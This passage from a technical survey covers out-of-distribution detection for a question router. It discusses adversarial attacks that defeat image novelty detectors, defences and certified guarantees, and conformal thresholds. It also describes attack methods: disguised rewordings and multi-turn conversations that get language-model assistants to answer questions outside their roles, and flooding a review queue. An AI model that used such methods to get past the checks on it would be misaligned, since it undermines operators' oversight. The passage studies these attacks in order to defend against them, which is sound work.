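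An attacker could also flood the queue with questions that really are strange, which takes no knowledge of the detector. Reviewers could probably dismiss many of those at a glance, whereas altered law questions look like ordinary work. Limiting how many flagged questions each sender can add would help against one account but not thousands. The system also needs a safe rule for when the queue is full. If it sends the overflow to the graders, an attacker can flood the queue to get out-of-domain questions accepted.

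### How small changes defeat image detectors

Most measurements come from images, where researchers can define a small change precisely. They usually let the attacker change each of a pixel's colour values by at most ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is a fraction of that range, so ε = 1/255 allows a change of one step, which people can't see. The attacker usually knows all the model's parameters and uses them to search for the most damaging change. The search may miss it, so the measured error is a lower limit on the worst-case error.

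Chen and colleagues altered both familiar and outside images by at most 1/255. The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over six outside datasets. ALOE is their own defence.

| Detector | FPR95, unaltered | FPR95, altered | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 51.7% | 100.0% | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 31.0% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 32.5% |
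| Outlier exposure | 4.5% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| ALOE | 5.5% | 54.0% | 98.3% | 91.3% |

Outlier exposure separated familiar from outside images almost perfectly when the images were unaltered, but it was useless when they were altered, so its performance on unaltered images did not predict its performance under attack. The attack made the first three detectors rank outside images as more familiar than the familiar ones.

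*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 detectors applied after training would flag familiar images that had been altered to make a classifier mislabel them. The attacks didn't target the detectors. On a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, with changes of at most 4/255, energy had an AUROC of 0.1% for separating altered images from unaltered ones, and the largest probability had 4.1%, probably because the attack had made the classifier extremely confident in its wrong answers. The Mahalanobis distance reached 99.95%, but fell to 49.2% against an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a mislabeling. On this classifier, none of the 16 detectors exceeded 66% against that attack.

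It isn't clear that a novelty detector should flag altered images. Chen and colleagues count them as familiar because their content hasn't changed, and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work for needlessly rejecting altered images by treating them as unfamiliar. Likewise, a lease question altered so that the router sends it to the finance grader is still a law question. Flagging it would prevent a wrong verdict, but it would be better if the router still sent it to the law grader.

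### Adversarial training

ALOE uses adversarial training, which means training on the most damaging altered inputs that the developer can find. Its loss is the outlier exposure loss with a maximum inside each average:

L = mean over familiar x of max_δ [−log p(y|x + δ)] + λ · mean over outside x′ of max_δ [−(1/K) Σ log p(k|x′ + δ)]

At each step, the training program searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the classifier to lower the loss on that altered image. The classifier thus learns to give nearly the same output when a training image changes slightly. The search makes training much slower, and the protection depends on the size of change used. Chen and colleagues trained and tested ALOE with small changes. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, retested it with changes of size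 8/255, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outside data. Its AUROC fell from 78.8% to 16.1%.

AROS starts with an adversarially trained classifier and creates artificial outside examples from the sparse edges of each class's features. It then passes the features z through a layer that changes them according to the differential equation dz/dt = h(z). Training shapes h so that familiar and outside inputs settle at separate resting points. If the equation near a resting point were dz/dt = −z, for example, a disturbance of 0.5 would shrink to 0.5e⁻³, or about 0.025, by time 3. A large enough disturbance could still push an input towards the wrong resting point.

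Over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS had an average AUROC of 82.0% on unaltered images and 74.0% when the attack altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. The next best method under attack scored about 44%. The attack changed small images by at most 8/255 and large ones by at most 4/255. The best detector on unaltered images averaged 93.4% but fell to 1.6% under attack, so AROS is much more robust but performs somewhat worse on unaltered images.

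### A defence without retraining

AROS needs special training, which may be impractical for a router already in use. The newest defence, ROSS, can be added to a trained classifier. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make 25 copies of an input with random noise and compute an ordinary familiarity score for each, with higher scores meaning more familiar. They take the median score, m, and the median distance of the scores from m, called s. They expect unfamiliar inputs to have less stable scores, so a larger s. The final score is

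S = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/s)

where c is the 5th percentile of m among familiar inputs and λ is 0.05. Suppose c is 5 and two inputs both have a median of 7. If s is 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their scores are 17 and 7.2. An input with a median below 5 gets no bonus for stability, because some very unfamiliar inputs have steady but low scores.

Stoica and colleagues measured the two directions of attack separately. The table gives AUROC for fDBD, a detector that estimates how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundaries, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

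| Largest change | fDBD, familiar altered | fDBD, outside altered | With ROSS, familiar altered | With ROSS, outside altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.2% | 69.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 4/255 | 58.9% | 43.5% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| 8/255 | 35.5% | 17.9% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

ROSS protects about equally in both directions, whereas some earlier defences helped in one and hurt in the other. But at 8/255 it accepted 82% of altered outside images at the usual threshold, and with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data its AUROC was below 50%. AROS averaged an AUROC of about 83% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even though its attacker altered both kinds of image at once. The two papers used different networks and outside datasets, so their results are only roughly comparable.

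ROSS's performance also depends on the amount of noise. With another familiarity score and very light noise, its AUROC was 91.2% on unaltered images but 18.9% on outside images altered by up to 8/255. Heavy noise gave 58.8% and 50.5%, and the setting Stoica and colleagues chose gave 84.7% and 54.3%.

The ROSS paper mainly tests attacks on the underlying score, not on the ROSS score. It reports that attacks aimed at ROSS were weaker, but describes only a small test of this. In a related task, detecting defects in photographs, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that an attacker who accounted for every part of the defence usually lowered its AUROC by another 5 to 10 points. A defence tested only against standard attacks may therefore look stronger than it is.

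### Certified bounds

A certificate replaces the search for a damaging change with a proof that no permitted change can succeed. Interval bound propagation can provide such a proof by tracking the highest and lowest value that each number inside a network could take. Suppose a network computes 2a − 3b from two pixel values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The result is 0.4 without changes and can't exceed 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) = 0.9. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence. This limit is often higher than the confidence an attacker could actually produce, because the calculation uses the worst case for each number separately, and there may be no single change that produces all of those worst cases at once.

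Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train a classifier to lower this limit around outside examples. The limits were also useful for kinds of outside image absent from training, and the classifier lost little accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports similar guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy or of the ability to detect unaltered outside images. Its classifier also becomes less confident far from the training data, which addresses the open-space problem. These guarantees cover small changes to the outside images tested, but an outside image that already looks familiar before any change can still go undetected.

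Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this answer can't change within a certain distance of the input. For a yes/no detector, that distance is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the more common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside. If 90% of noisy copies get the answer "unfamiliar" and σ is 0.25, R is 0.32. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 1/255 moves it a distance of √3072/255, or 0.22, which the guarantee covers. Changing them all by 2/255 moves it 0.43, which it doesn't.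 Nothing better is possible from p and σ alone, because beyond R some classifier with the same p would change its answer.

### Disguised questions

Text has no obvious equivalent of a one-step change in colour, because replacing even one word can reverse a question's meaning. A question can also keep its meaning when every word is rewritten, so researchers test rewordings that preserve what the question asks.

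In OffTopicEval, the benchmark of assistants with narrow jobs, Lei and colleagues had a language model rewrite each exam question to seem part of the assistant's job. A second model judged that 98.6% of the rewrites kept the original meaning. The table shows how often each model accepted proper requests and refused off-topic ones in English.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Reworded questions refused |
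|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Models that refused nearly all direct questions refused between 28.7% and 99.2% of reworded ones, so the direct test alone couldn't identify the robust models. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused reworded questions more often than direct ones, perhaps because the bare exam format of the direct questions had prompted it to answer.

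These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well resist such rewording better. But a determined attack would be harder to resist than this test, because the rewriter tailored its wording to the assistant's job and not to a particular model's weaknesses. Lei and colleagues found another disguise that got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer coding questions outside their roles.

They tried adding two instructions. One tells the model to restate the question in its shortest form before answering it, and the other is the reminder about standing instructions described earlier. Each cell below gives the share of reworded questions refused, then the share of proper requests accepted.

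| Model | No addition | Restate the question | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.4% / 99.1% | 74.5% / 98.4% | 73.4% / 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.2% / 99.6% | 37.1% / 91.4% | 85.4% / 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 24.0% / 84.6% | 73.3% / 88.6% | 96.8% / 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.3% / 96.7% | 70.6% / 81.9% | 93.8% / 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.2% / 73.7% | 19.5% / 92.7% | 69.3% / 37.1% |

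The reminder recovered most of the lost refusals for Llama and Qwen with little or no downside. Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma seem to have become more likely to refuse questions in general. GPT-5 still answered about a quarter of the disguised questions with either instruction.

Lei and colleagues conclude that letting a model reason before it answers makes it easier to fool, but their results are mixed. Reasoning raised Qwen-3 30B's refusal of reworded questions from 24.0% to 93.1% but lowered Qwen-3 32B's from 17.5% to 3.9%.

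Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, also refused less often once it had answered one disguised question. In the same conversation, its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on direct questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on reworded ones. A language-model router should therefore classify each question without the earlier exchanges in its context. When a question depends on those exchanges, the developer could supply a short summary of them, though this could reintroduce some of the disguise.

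### Bounding the chance of an off-topic answer

The image certificates cover small changes to a given input. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a guaranteed limit, for every possible prompt, on the probability that a system will produce a particular off-topic answer.

Their method, VALID, uses a capable general model, L, and a small guide model, G, trained only on text from the permitted domain. The general model proposes an answer y to a prompt x, and the system returns it only if

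log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times, and then abstains. An off-topic answer tends to fail because the general model finds it likely and the guide finds it very unlikely.

The guarantee follows from the test. On one attempt, the system can return y only if L proposes it and it passes, and it passes only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y). With T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

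2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so no wording of the prompt can change this limit. Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and an off-topic answer has 20 tokens to which the guide gives an average probability of 0.01 (a geometric mean). Then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰ and the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. For an in-domain answer of the same length whose tokens average 0.05, the limit is about 12,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the guarantee doesn't restrict that answer.

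The limit applies to one exact answer, but there are vast numbers of off-topic answers. If a million of them each had a limit of 10⁻⁵, the limits would add up to 10, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues can't calculate the total, so they report the largest limit over a finite set of off-topic answers. A certificate at 10⁻⁵ therefore doesn't mean that the system goes off topic once in 100,000 prompts.

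They tested VALID on medical questions, using an 8-billion-parameter general model and a guide model about a fortieth of its size. Used as a detector, the ratio could reject 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones. Certifying every off-topic answer in the test set at 10⁻⁵ required a stricter threshold, which rejected 15% of the medical answers. On a medical benchmark, an item counted only if the model chose the right answer and the system didn't reject it. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more attempts recovers some legitimate answers, and the limit grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, T.

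Hiding the prompt from the guide also has a drawback. In an example from Emde and colleagues, someone asks a tax assistant how often to shower, and it answers "Once a year." The answer could pass because it is a normal thing to write about tax. The guide also lacks the knowledge to distinguish a correct answer from a similar but wrong one.

VALID could restrict an assistant that answers questions, but it wouldn't protect the three-grader router. Its guarantee depends on the system generating the text, whereas users can submit any question they choose. It wouldn't help much with the graders' output either, because the guide would treat a score of 9 the same way whatever the question was about.

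## Setting the rejection threshold and what can be guaranteed

Every novelty score needs a threshold above which the router rejects a question. Developers usually set it using only familiar questions, so they don't control the share of outside questions that get through. On the OpenOOD benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the share of outside images that got through ranged from 32% to 91%, as Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak note in *ASAT* (2025).

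### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the three-grader router receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 are out-of-domain, and its threshold accepts 95% of the in-domain questions. The router then flags 5% of the 9,900 in-domain questions, or 495.

| | FPR95 of 60% | FPR95 of 20% | FPR95 of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions flagged | 495 | 495 | 495 |
| Out-of-domain questions flagged | 40 | 80 | 100 |
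| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| Out-of-domain questions misrouted | 60 | 20 | 0 |

Cutting FPR95 from 60% to 20% removes two thirds of the misrouted questions, but a reviewer would still see about six false alarms for each correct flag. Even a detector that caught everything would produce five. In general, if a share π of questions come from outside, the detector catches a share c of them, and the false alarm rate is a, then

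share of flags that are right = πc / [πc + (1 − π)a]

When outside questions are rare (π is small), the share of flags that are right is roughly πc/a, so lowering the false alarm rate a can improve it more than raising the catch rate c. If a stricter threshold flagged 1% of familiar questions and still caught 30 of the 100 outside ones, 23% of flags would be right. But the router would misroute 70 outside questions instead of 60.

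The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how much of the traffic is out-of-domain. In the earlier example with an FPR95 of 65%, a tenth of the questions were out-of-domain, and 35 of the 80 flags (44%) were correct. A developer therefore can't work out from a published FPR95 or AUROC alone how many flags will be correct.

### Conformal p-values

A threshold that accepts 95% of one sample of familiar questions may accept more or fewer of the next. Conformal p-values account for this. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study them for exactly this purpose. The developer sets aside n familiar questions that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes their novelty scores. A new question x with novelty score S(x) gets

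p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration questions, if four of them score at least as high as the new question, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A router that rejects questions with p ≤ 0.05 would reject this one, and any other question for which at most 49 calibration questions score at least as high.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. If the new question is familiar in this sense, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It lands in the top 50 with probability 50/1,000, so the false alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores. It fails if the calibration questions are tidy and the new ones contain slang, or if the router trained on the calibration questions and therefore scores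 them as unusually familiar.

The guarantee is that a familiar question gets a p-value of t or less with a probability of at most t. It doesn't limit the share of out-of-domain questions that the router accepts. If a random number generator supplied the novelty scores, the p-values would still be valid. With t = 0.05, the router would then reject 5% of familiar questions and accept 95% of out-of-domain ones.

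A p-value of 0.005 also doesn't mean that the question has a 0.5% chance of being familiar. In the example with an FPR95 of 60%, more than 92% of the questions with p ≤ 0.05 are familiar.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. The actual false alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta distribution. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* by dividing about 530,000 pictures of house numbers into 53 calibration sets, and the 53 false alarm rates fit the distribution almost exactly. With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and nearly half of all calibration sets give a rate above 5%. With 99 questions, the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

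A developer can be more certain that the false alarm rate stays below 5% by using a stricter rule. If the router rejects a question only when at most 40 of the 999 calibration questions score as high or higher, instead of at most 49, the true false alarm rate stays below 5% for at least nine in ten calibration sets. Bates and colleagues give corrections that hold for every threshold at once, so the developer can choose the threshold after seeing the scores. With this added certainty, the router catches fewer outside questions.

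### Testing thousands of questions

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each question separately. Someone who asks 20 ordinary law questions has about a 64% chance of having at least one flagged, if the flags are independent.

An operator with limited reviewers may care more about the share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps that share at or below a chosen level q on average. It ranks the p-values of m questions from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k questions. Bates and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

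For 10,000 questions and a q of 10%, the procedure needs a large calibration set. With 999 calibration questions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags questions with that p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. About ten of the 9,900 familiar questions would reach it by chance, so about 90 of the 100 outside questions would also have to score higher than every calibration question. Otherwise, the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing. With 99,999 calibration questions, it could flag a single very strange question on its own.

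Other ways of combining p-values fail because the p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outsiders. Bates and colleagues show that a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set. An unusually narrow calibration set makes every question in the batch look slightly strange, and the test counts this as thousands of independent pieces of evidence.

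### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) combines a conformal threshold with a test that monitors a whole stream of requests. It is for services built on a language model, such as a shop assistant that should turn away medical questions before the model writes an answer. The system works in three steps.

At each layer of the language model, the system trains a linear classifier on the model's internal values for the last token to separate familiar requests from a development set of outside ones. It keeps the layer whose classifier has the best AUROC on further development requests. It then uses familiar calibration requests to set a conformal threshold with a target false alarm rate of 5%.

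The last step accumulates evidence. The system starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each request by

0.30/0.05 = 6 if the threshold rejects the request, or 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 if it accepts it

The paper adds a small correction to the 0.05 for the size of the calibration set. If the true rejection rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74, or about 1, so the value doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the operator watches. Three rejections in a row raise the value from 1 to 216, which is past 100, so the system certifies that the stream differs from familiar traffic.

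Li and colleagues tested this on six combinations of familiar data and test stream. Each test stream came from a single source, so the outside streams contained only outside requests.

| Familiar data | Test stream | AUROC | Requests rejected | Streams certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Translation texts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 98% | 94% | 100% |
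| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 75% | 40% | 85% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds | 45% | 4% | 1% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | Paraphrases of familiar requests | 60% | 13% | 40% |
| Film-review sentences | More film-review sentences | 50% | 6% | 2% |

The system was nearly perfect when the subject changed completely, but on new kinds of banking request it rejected only about as many as random scores would have. A separate comparison on the same banking dataset gives an AUROC of 95.8%, so the result seems to depend greatly on how the test is set up. The three-grader router's problem with machine-learning questions is probably closer to the harder cases.

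The certificate also doesn't apply to individual requests, and it requires a stream in which a large share of requests are unfamiliar. With these multipliers, the evidence tends to grow only if the threshold rejects more than about 15% of requests. In the base-rate example, the router flags 535 of 10,000 questions, or 5.4%, so the evidence would usually shrink even though 100 questions are out-of-domain. The test is better suited to detecting a sudden change in the kind of traffic a service receives.

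The 1% limit depends on the true false alarm rate being no higher than the target. On one set of banking requests, the threshold rejected 8.6% of familiar requests instead of the target 5%. The test was small, so the difference might be due to chance. But if the true rate were 8.6%, the average multiplier would be about 1.19, and the evidence could grow even when every request was familiar.

A calibrated threshold can fail badly when exchangeability doesn't hold, as the paraphrases show. A language model had reworded supported banking requests without changing their meaning. When Li and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with the Mahalanobis distance, the system rejected all of these paraphrases, although the target was 5%. It rejected only 18% of the new kinds of banking request, so it was far more sensitive to wording than to meaning.

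### Separate thresholds for each domain

A single threshold controls the false alarm rate across all familiar questions combined. Suppose 80% of these questions are about law, 10% about finance and 10% about healthcare. If the router flags 2% of law questions, 10% of finance questions and 24% of healthcare questions, the overall rate is 5%, but healthcare users get much worse service.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each domain separately, but this has to rely on predicted domains because a new question's true domain is unknown. The router can compare a question it has labelled "law" with calibration questions it also labelled "law", and the guarantee then covers familiar questions with that predicted label. It doesn't cover all true law questions, since the router assigns some of them to other domains. Separate calibration also leaves fewer calibration questions for each domain.

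Manoharan (2026), in *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*, works out how much of a guarantee survives the router's mistakes. The July 2026 paper is about search over documents from several fields, where a query about nutrition may return papers on another subject. It aims to limit the average share of wrong-domain documents in the top ten results, separately for each true domain. One part of the labelled calibration data measures the router's errors, and another sets a filter for each predicted domain. With high probability,

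average wrong-domain share for domain c ≤ (1 − r) · α/(1 − g) + r

Here α is the limit that calibration establishes for queries the router assigns to domain c, r is an upper estimate of the share of the domain's own queries that it sends elsewhere, and g is an upper estimate of the share of queries assigned to c that belong to another domain. Adding r to the limit covers the worst case for misrouted queries, in which all their results come from the wrong domain. Dividing by 1 − g allows for the possibility that queries from other domains had perfect results, which would make the group's average better than the average for the domain's own queries.

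A developer who wants a particular limit can solve for α. For finance, r was 0.03 and g was 0.02. A limit of 15% therefore requires

α = (0.15 − 0.03) × 0.98 / 0.97 ≈ 0.12

which the method could certify every time. For nutrition, r was 0.11 and g was 0.15, so the same limit requires an α of about 0.04. The method achieved this in only 34% of 1,000 random divisions of the calibration data. For scientific claims, r was 0.23 and the requested limit was 5%. No filter can make up for that, so the method abstains and returns no results.

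Manoharan reports no violations for any domain in the 1,000 trials, but much of this record is due to abstaining. A method that controlled only the average over all domains exceeded the limit for scientific claims every time and the limit for nutrition 53% of the time. Looser limits gave more useful results on scientific claims, the hard domain. Manoharan's method could guarantee that at most 40% of the documents there came from the wrong domain, down from 63% without a filter, but the top ten results then contained only 12% of the relevant documents.

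The same reasoning applies to graders. If the router may send 8% of healthcare questions to the wrong grader, and nothing is known about the verdicts those questions get, the guaranteed limit on wrong healthcare verdicts cannot be below 8%, however good the healthcare grader is. The formula also assumes that every query belongs to a known domain, so its guarantee does not cover the machine-learning question.

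### When familiar questions change

Calibration goes out of date as users, products and laws change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured this in 96 combinations of model and data, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false alarm rate produced a 19.4% rate on new data from known domains.

Some detectors try to keep up by learning from their own decisions. They add the strangest-looking inputs in each batch to a store of examples from outside the known domains, then rate new inputs partly by their resemblance to the store. If 1% of inputs come from outside, a batch of 64 often contains none, but the detector still adds a fixed share of the batch to the store. Familiar inputs then enter the store and make similar inputs look stranger, so the detector adds more of them.

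Balachandran found that the share of wrong additions rises almost linearly with ρ, the share of the store that is already wrong, and is about 0.05 + 0.945ρ. The store settles where the two shares are equal, at 0.05/(1 − 0.945), or about 91% wrong. Measured stores were over 90% wrong when outside inputs were rare and came in bursts, and AUROC fell by 11 to 16 points on average. Comparing candidates only with a fixed set of known familiar inputs, not with the store, kept the error to about a tenth. But the cleaner store didn't improve detection either, so a developer would lose little by going without a store.

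A deeper problem with recalibrating on recent traffic is that the scores alone can't show whether familiar questions have changed or outside questions have arrived. Suppose the target is to flag at most 10% of familiar questions, and 14.5% of all questions now exceed the old threshold. Familiar questions may have become more unusual, in which case the detector can flag at most 10 of every 14.5 questions above the threshold without missing its target. Or outside questions that look just like the strangest familiar ones may make up 5% of traffic (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145), in which case the detector should flag all of those outside questions. Because the scores are identical in both cases, Balachandran proves that a detector without labels that always meets its target can catch at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of such outside questions.

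That is a worst case, and an assumption about the traffic can make recalibration safe. If a developer is confident that at most 5% of questions come from outside the known domains, the detector can flag the strangest 9.5% of recent traffic. Even if every flag were wrong, it would have flagged at most 10% of the familiar questions, though a real system needs a margin for sampling error. In cases where drift had mattered, a version that estimates the outside share from the data had an average false alarm rate of 4.2%, below the 10% target. It typically caught about two thirds of what an ideal threshold would have caught.

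A system also needs a rule for when to recalibrate. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a procedure that starts a new calibration stage whenever recent errors differ from the target by more than a set amount. For the three graders, a simpler safeguard is for people to check the domain of a small random sample of questions each month and use those from known domains as the new calibration set. The sample must include both questions the router accepted and questions it flagged, because the router flags questions that look unusual.

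### Limiting missed questions

Setting a limit on misses requires evidence about the outside questions that actually arrive. In *ASAT*, a person labels every flagged input and a random 20% of accepted ones. In the base-rate example with an FPR95 of 60%, the reviewers would find the 40 outside questions that the router flagged and about 12 of the 60 it accepted. They see only a fifth of the accepted questions, so each of those 12 counts five times, which gives the correct estimate of 60 misses among the 100 outside questions. This takes about 2,400 labels, 535 for the flagged questions and about 1,900 for accepted ones.

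The system adjusts its threshold so that an upper bound on the miss rate stays below a target such as 5%. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) introduced this adjustment. Yamada and colleagues also retrain the novelty score on the outside inputs that people find. At first the system flags everything, because it has too few outside examples to support any bound. In Yamada and colleagues' main tests, 20% of inputs came from outside the known domains, and this initial phase would last much longer if only 1% did.

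Both systems kept the miss rate below 5% while the source of outside images stayed the same. When the source changed from images that were easily recognised as unfamiliar to images that resembled the known classes, the miss rate rose above 5% until the system had collected enough new examples. The retrained score initially did worse than the fixed one because it was tuned to the earlier outside images. The formal guarantee covers only an unchanging source, and it applies to a more conservative version of the system than the one tested.

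With a different kind of label, a threshold can be set to limit wrong decisions among accepted inputs. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, route questions between a cheap language model and an expensive one. They count a failure when the cheap model is wrong on a question the expensive one would have got right. On school mathematics problems, with failures limited to 30%, a threshold tuned to meet the limit on validation data had a test failure rate of 31.7%. A threshold chosen to keep the upper confidence bound on the failure rate below 30% had a test failure rate of 28.0%, but it sent only 37% of questions to the cheap model, compared with 60% for the first threshold. These figures come from a single split of the data, so the difference could partly be luck. The limit also applies only to the average across all questions, so the failure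 rate on one type of problem could exceed it.

Another guarantee covers new classes directly. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) returns a set of possible labels, which can include a "joker" for any class not yet seen, and limits how often the set omits the right label. It assumes that new classes will keep appearing as they did in the calibration data. That assumption suits a catalogue of rare species better than a router whose calibration data contains only law, finance and healthcare.

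Without labels from real traffic, developers often tune a detector on a few outside datasets they already have. Suppose the threshold starts at 20, 95% of familiar questions score below it, and every chess puzzle scores above 40. A developer who tests only on chess might raise the threshold to 35, which removes nearly all false alarms and still catches every puzzle. But unfamiliar machine-learning questions that score 25 would then get through, although the original threshold would have caught them.

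Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning set affected FPR95 so much that it could change which image detector came out best. They propose instead training several copies of the classifier, each without a different random group of the known classes, and choosing the detector settings that work best on average at detecting inputs from the missing classes. For detectors with many settings, this consistently beat tuning on random noise or on slightly altered familiar images, but it made little difference for detectors with few. A developer could likewise train the router without finance and see whether the detector flags finance questions. With only three domains, however, each trial removes a third of the router's domains, so the settings that suit the reduced routers may not suit the full one.

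## Choosing whether to abstain, fall back, ask or escalate

When the router uses a threshold to flag a question, the system can abstain and return no score, fall back to a general evaluator, ask the sender to clarify the question, or escalate it to a stronger model or a person. The best response and the right threshold both depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule for rejecting uncertain cases comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it for two classes, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) for any number of classes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c and a right answer has no loss. If the most likely label has probability p, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should reject when 1 − p is more than c.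 With c = 0.2, it answers only if p is above 0.8. It would answer whether p was 0.88 or 0.96, so the probabilities need to be accurate only near the cut-off.

Now suppose a wrong score from the law grader costs 10 and a review costs 1. Chow's rule sends a question to review when the chance of a wrong score is above 10%. But the rule assumes that the question belongs to a known domain. Let q be the chance that it doesn't, and suppose a misrouted question costs 50 because the grader's confident score may go straight into training. If the grader is right on 97% of familiar questions, then

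cost of accepting = 50q + (1 − q) × 0.03 × 10

The expected loss from accepting a question is about 0.80 if the probability q that it is unfamiliar is 0.01, and 1.29 if q is 0.02. If the reviewer is always right, every review has a loss of 1, so the system should accept the first question and review the second, even though the second is 98% likely to be familiar. Review becomes the better choice when q exceeds 0.7/49.7, or about 1.4%.

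A novelty score isn't a probability, so the developer has to estimate q, for example by having people label a sample of questions with similar scores. With 500 labels and a true q of 1.4%, the estimate is only accurate to within about one percentage point, which is too coarse to tell 1% from 2%. Choosing the wrong action near the switching point does little harm, though, because both actions have about the same expected loss there.

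Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove the general version. Their optimal rule rejects an input x when

r(x) + (C_miss − C_catch) · [π/(1 − π)] · g(x) > C_reject

Here r(x) is the expected cost of an error if x is familiar, π is the share of inputs that come from outside the known domains, and g(x) is how common x is among outside inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones. C_miss and C_catch are the costs of accepting and rejecting an outside input, and C_reject is the cost of rejecting a familiar one. With costs of 50, 1 and 1, the formula gives the same switching point of 1.4%. If π is zero, the second term is zero, which leaves Chow's rule.

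Because the two terms add up, a question can need a review for either reason or for a little of both.

| Question | Chance of being out-of-domain | Grader's accuracy if it is familiar | Cost of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 0.1% | 97% | 0.35 |
| Obscure trust law | 0.1% | 85% | 1.55 |
| Lease in slang | 0.8% | 93% | 1.09 |
| Machine learning | 30% | 97% | 15.21 |

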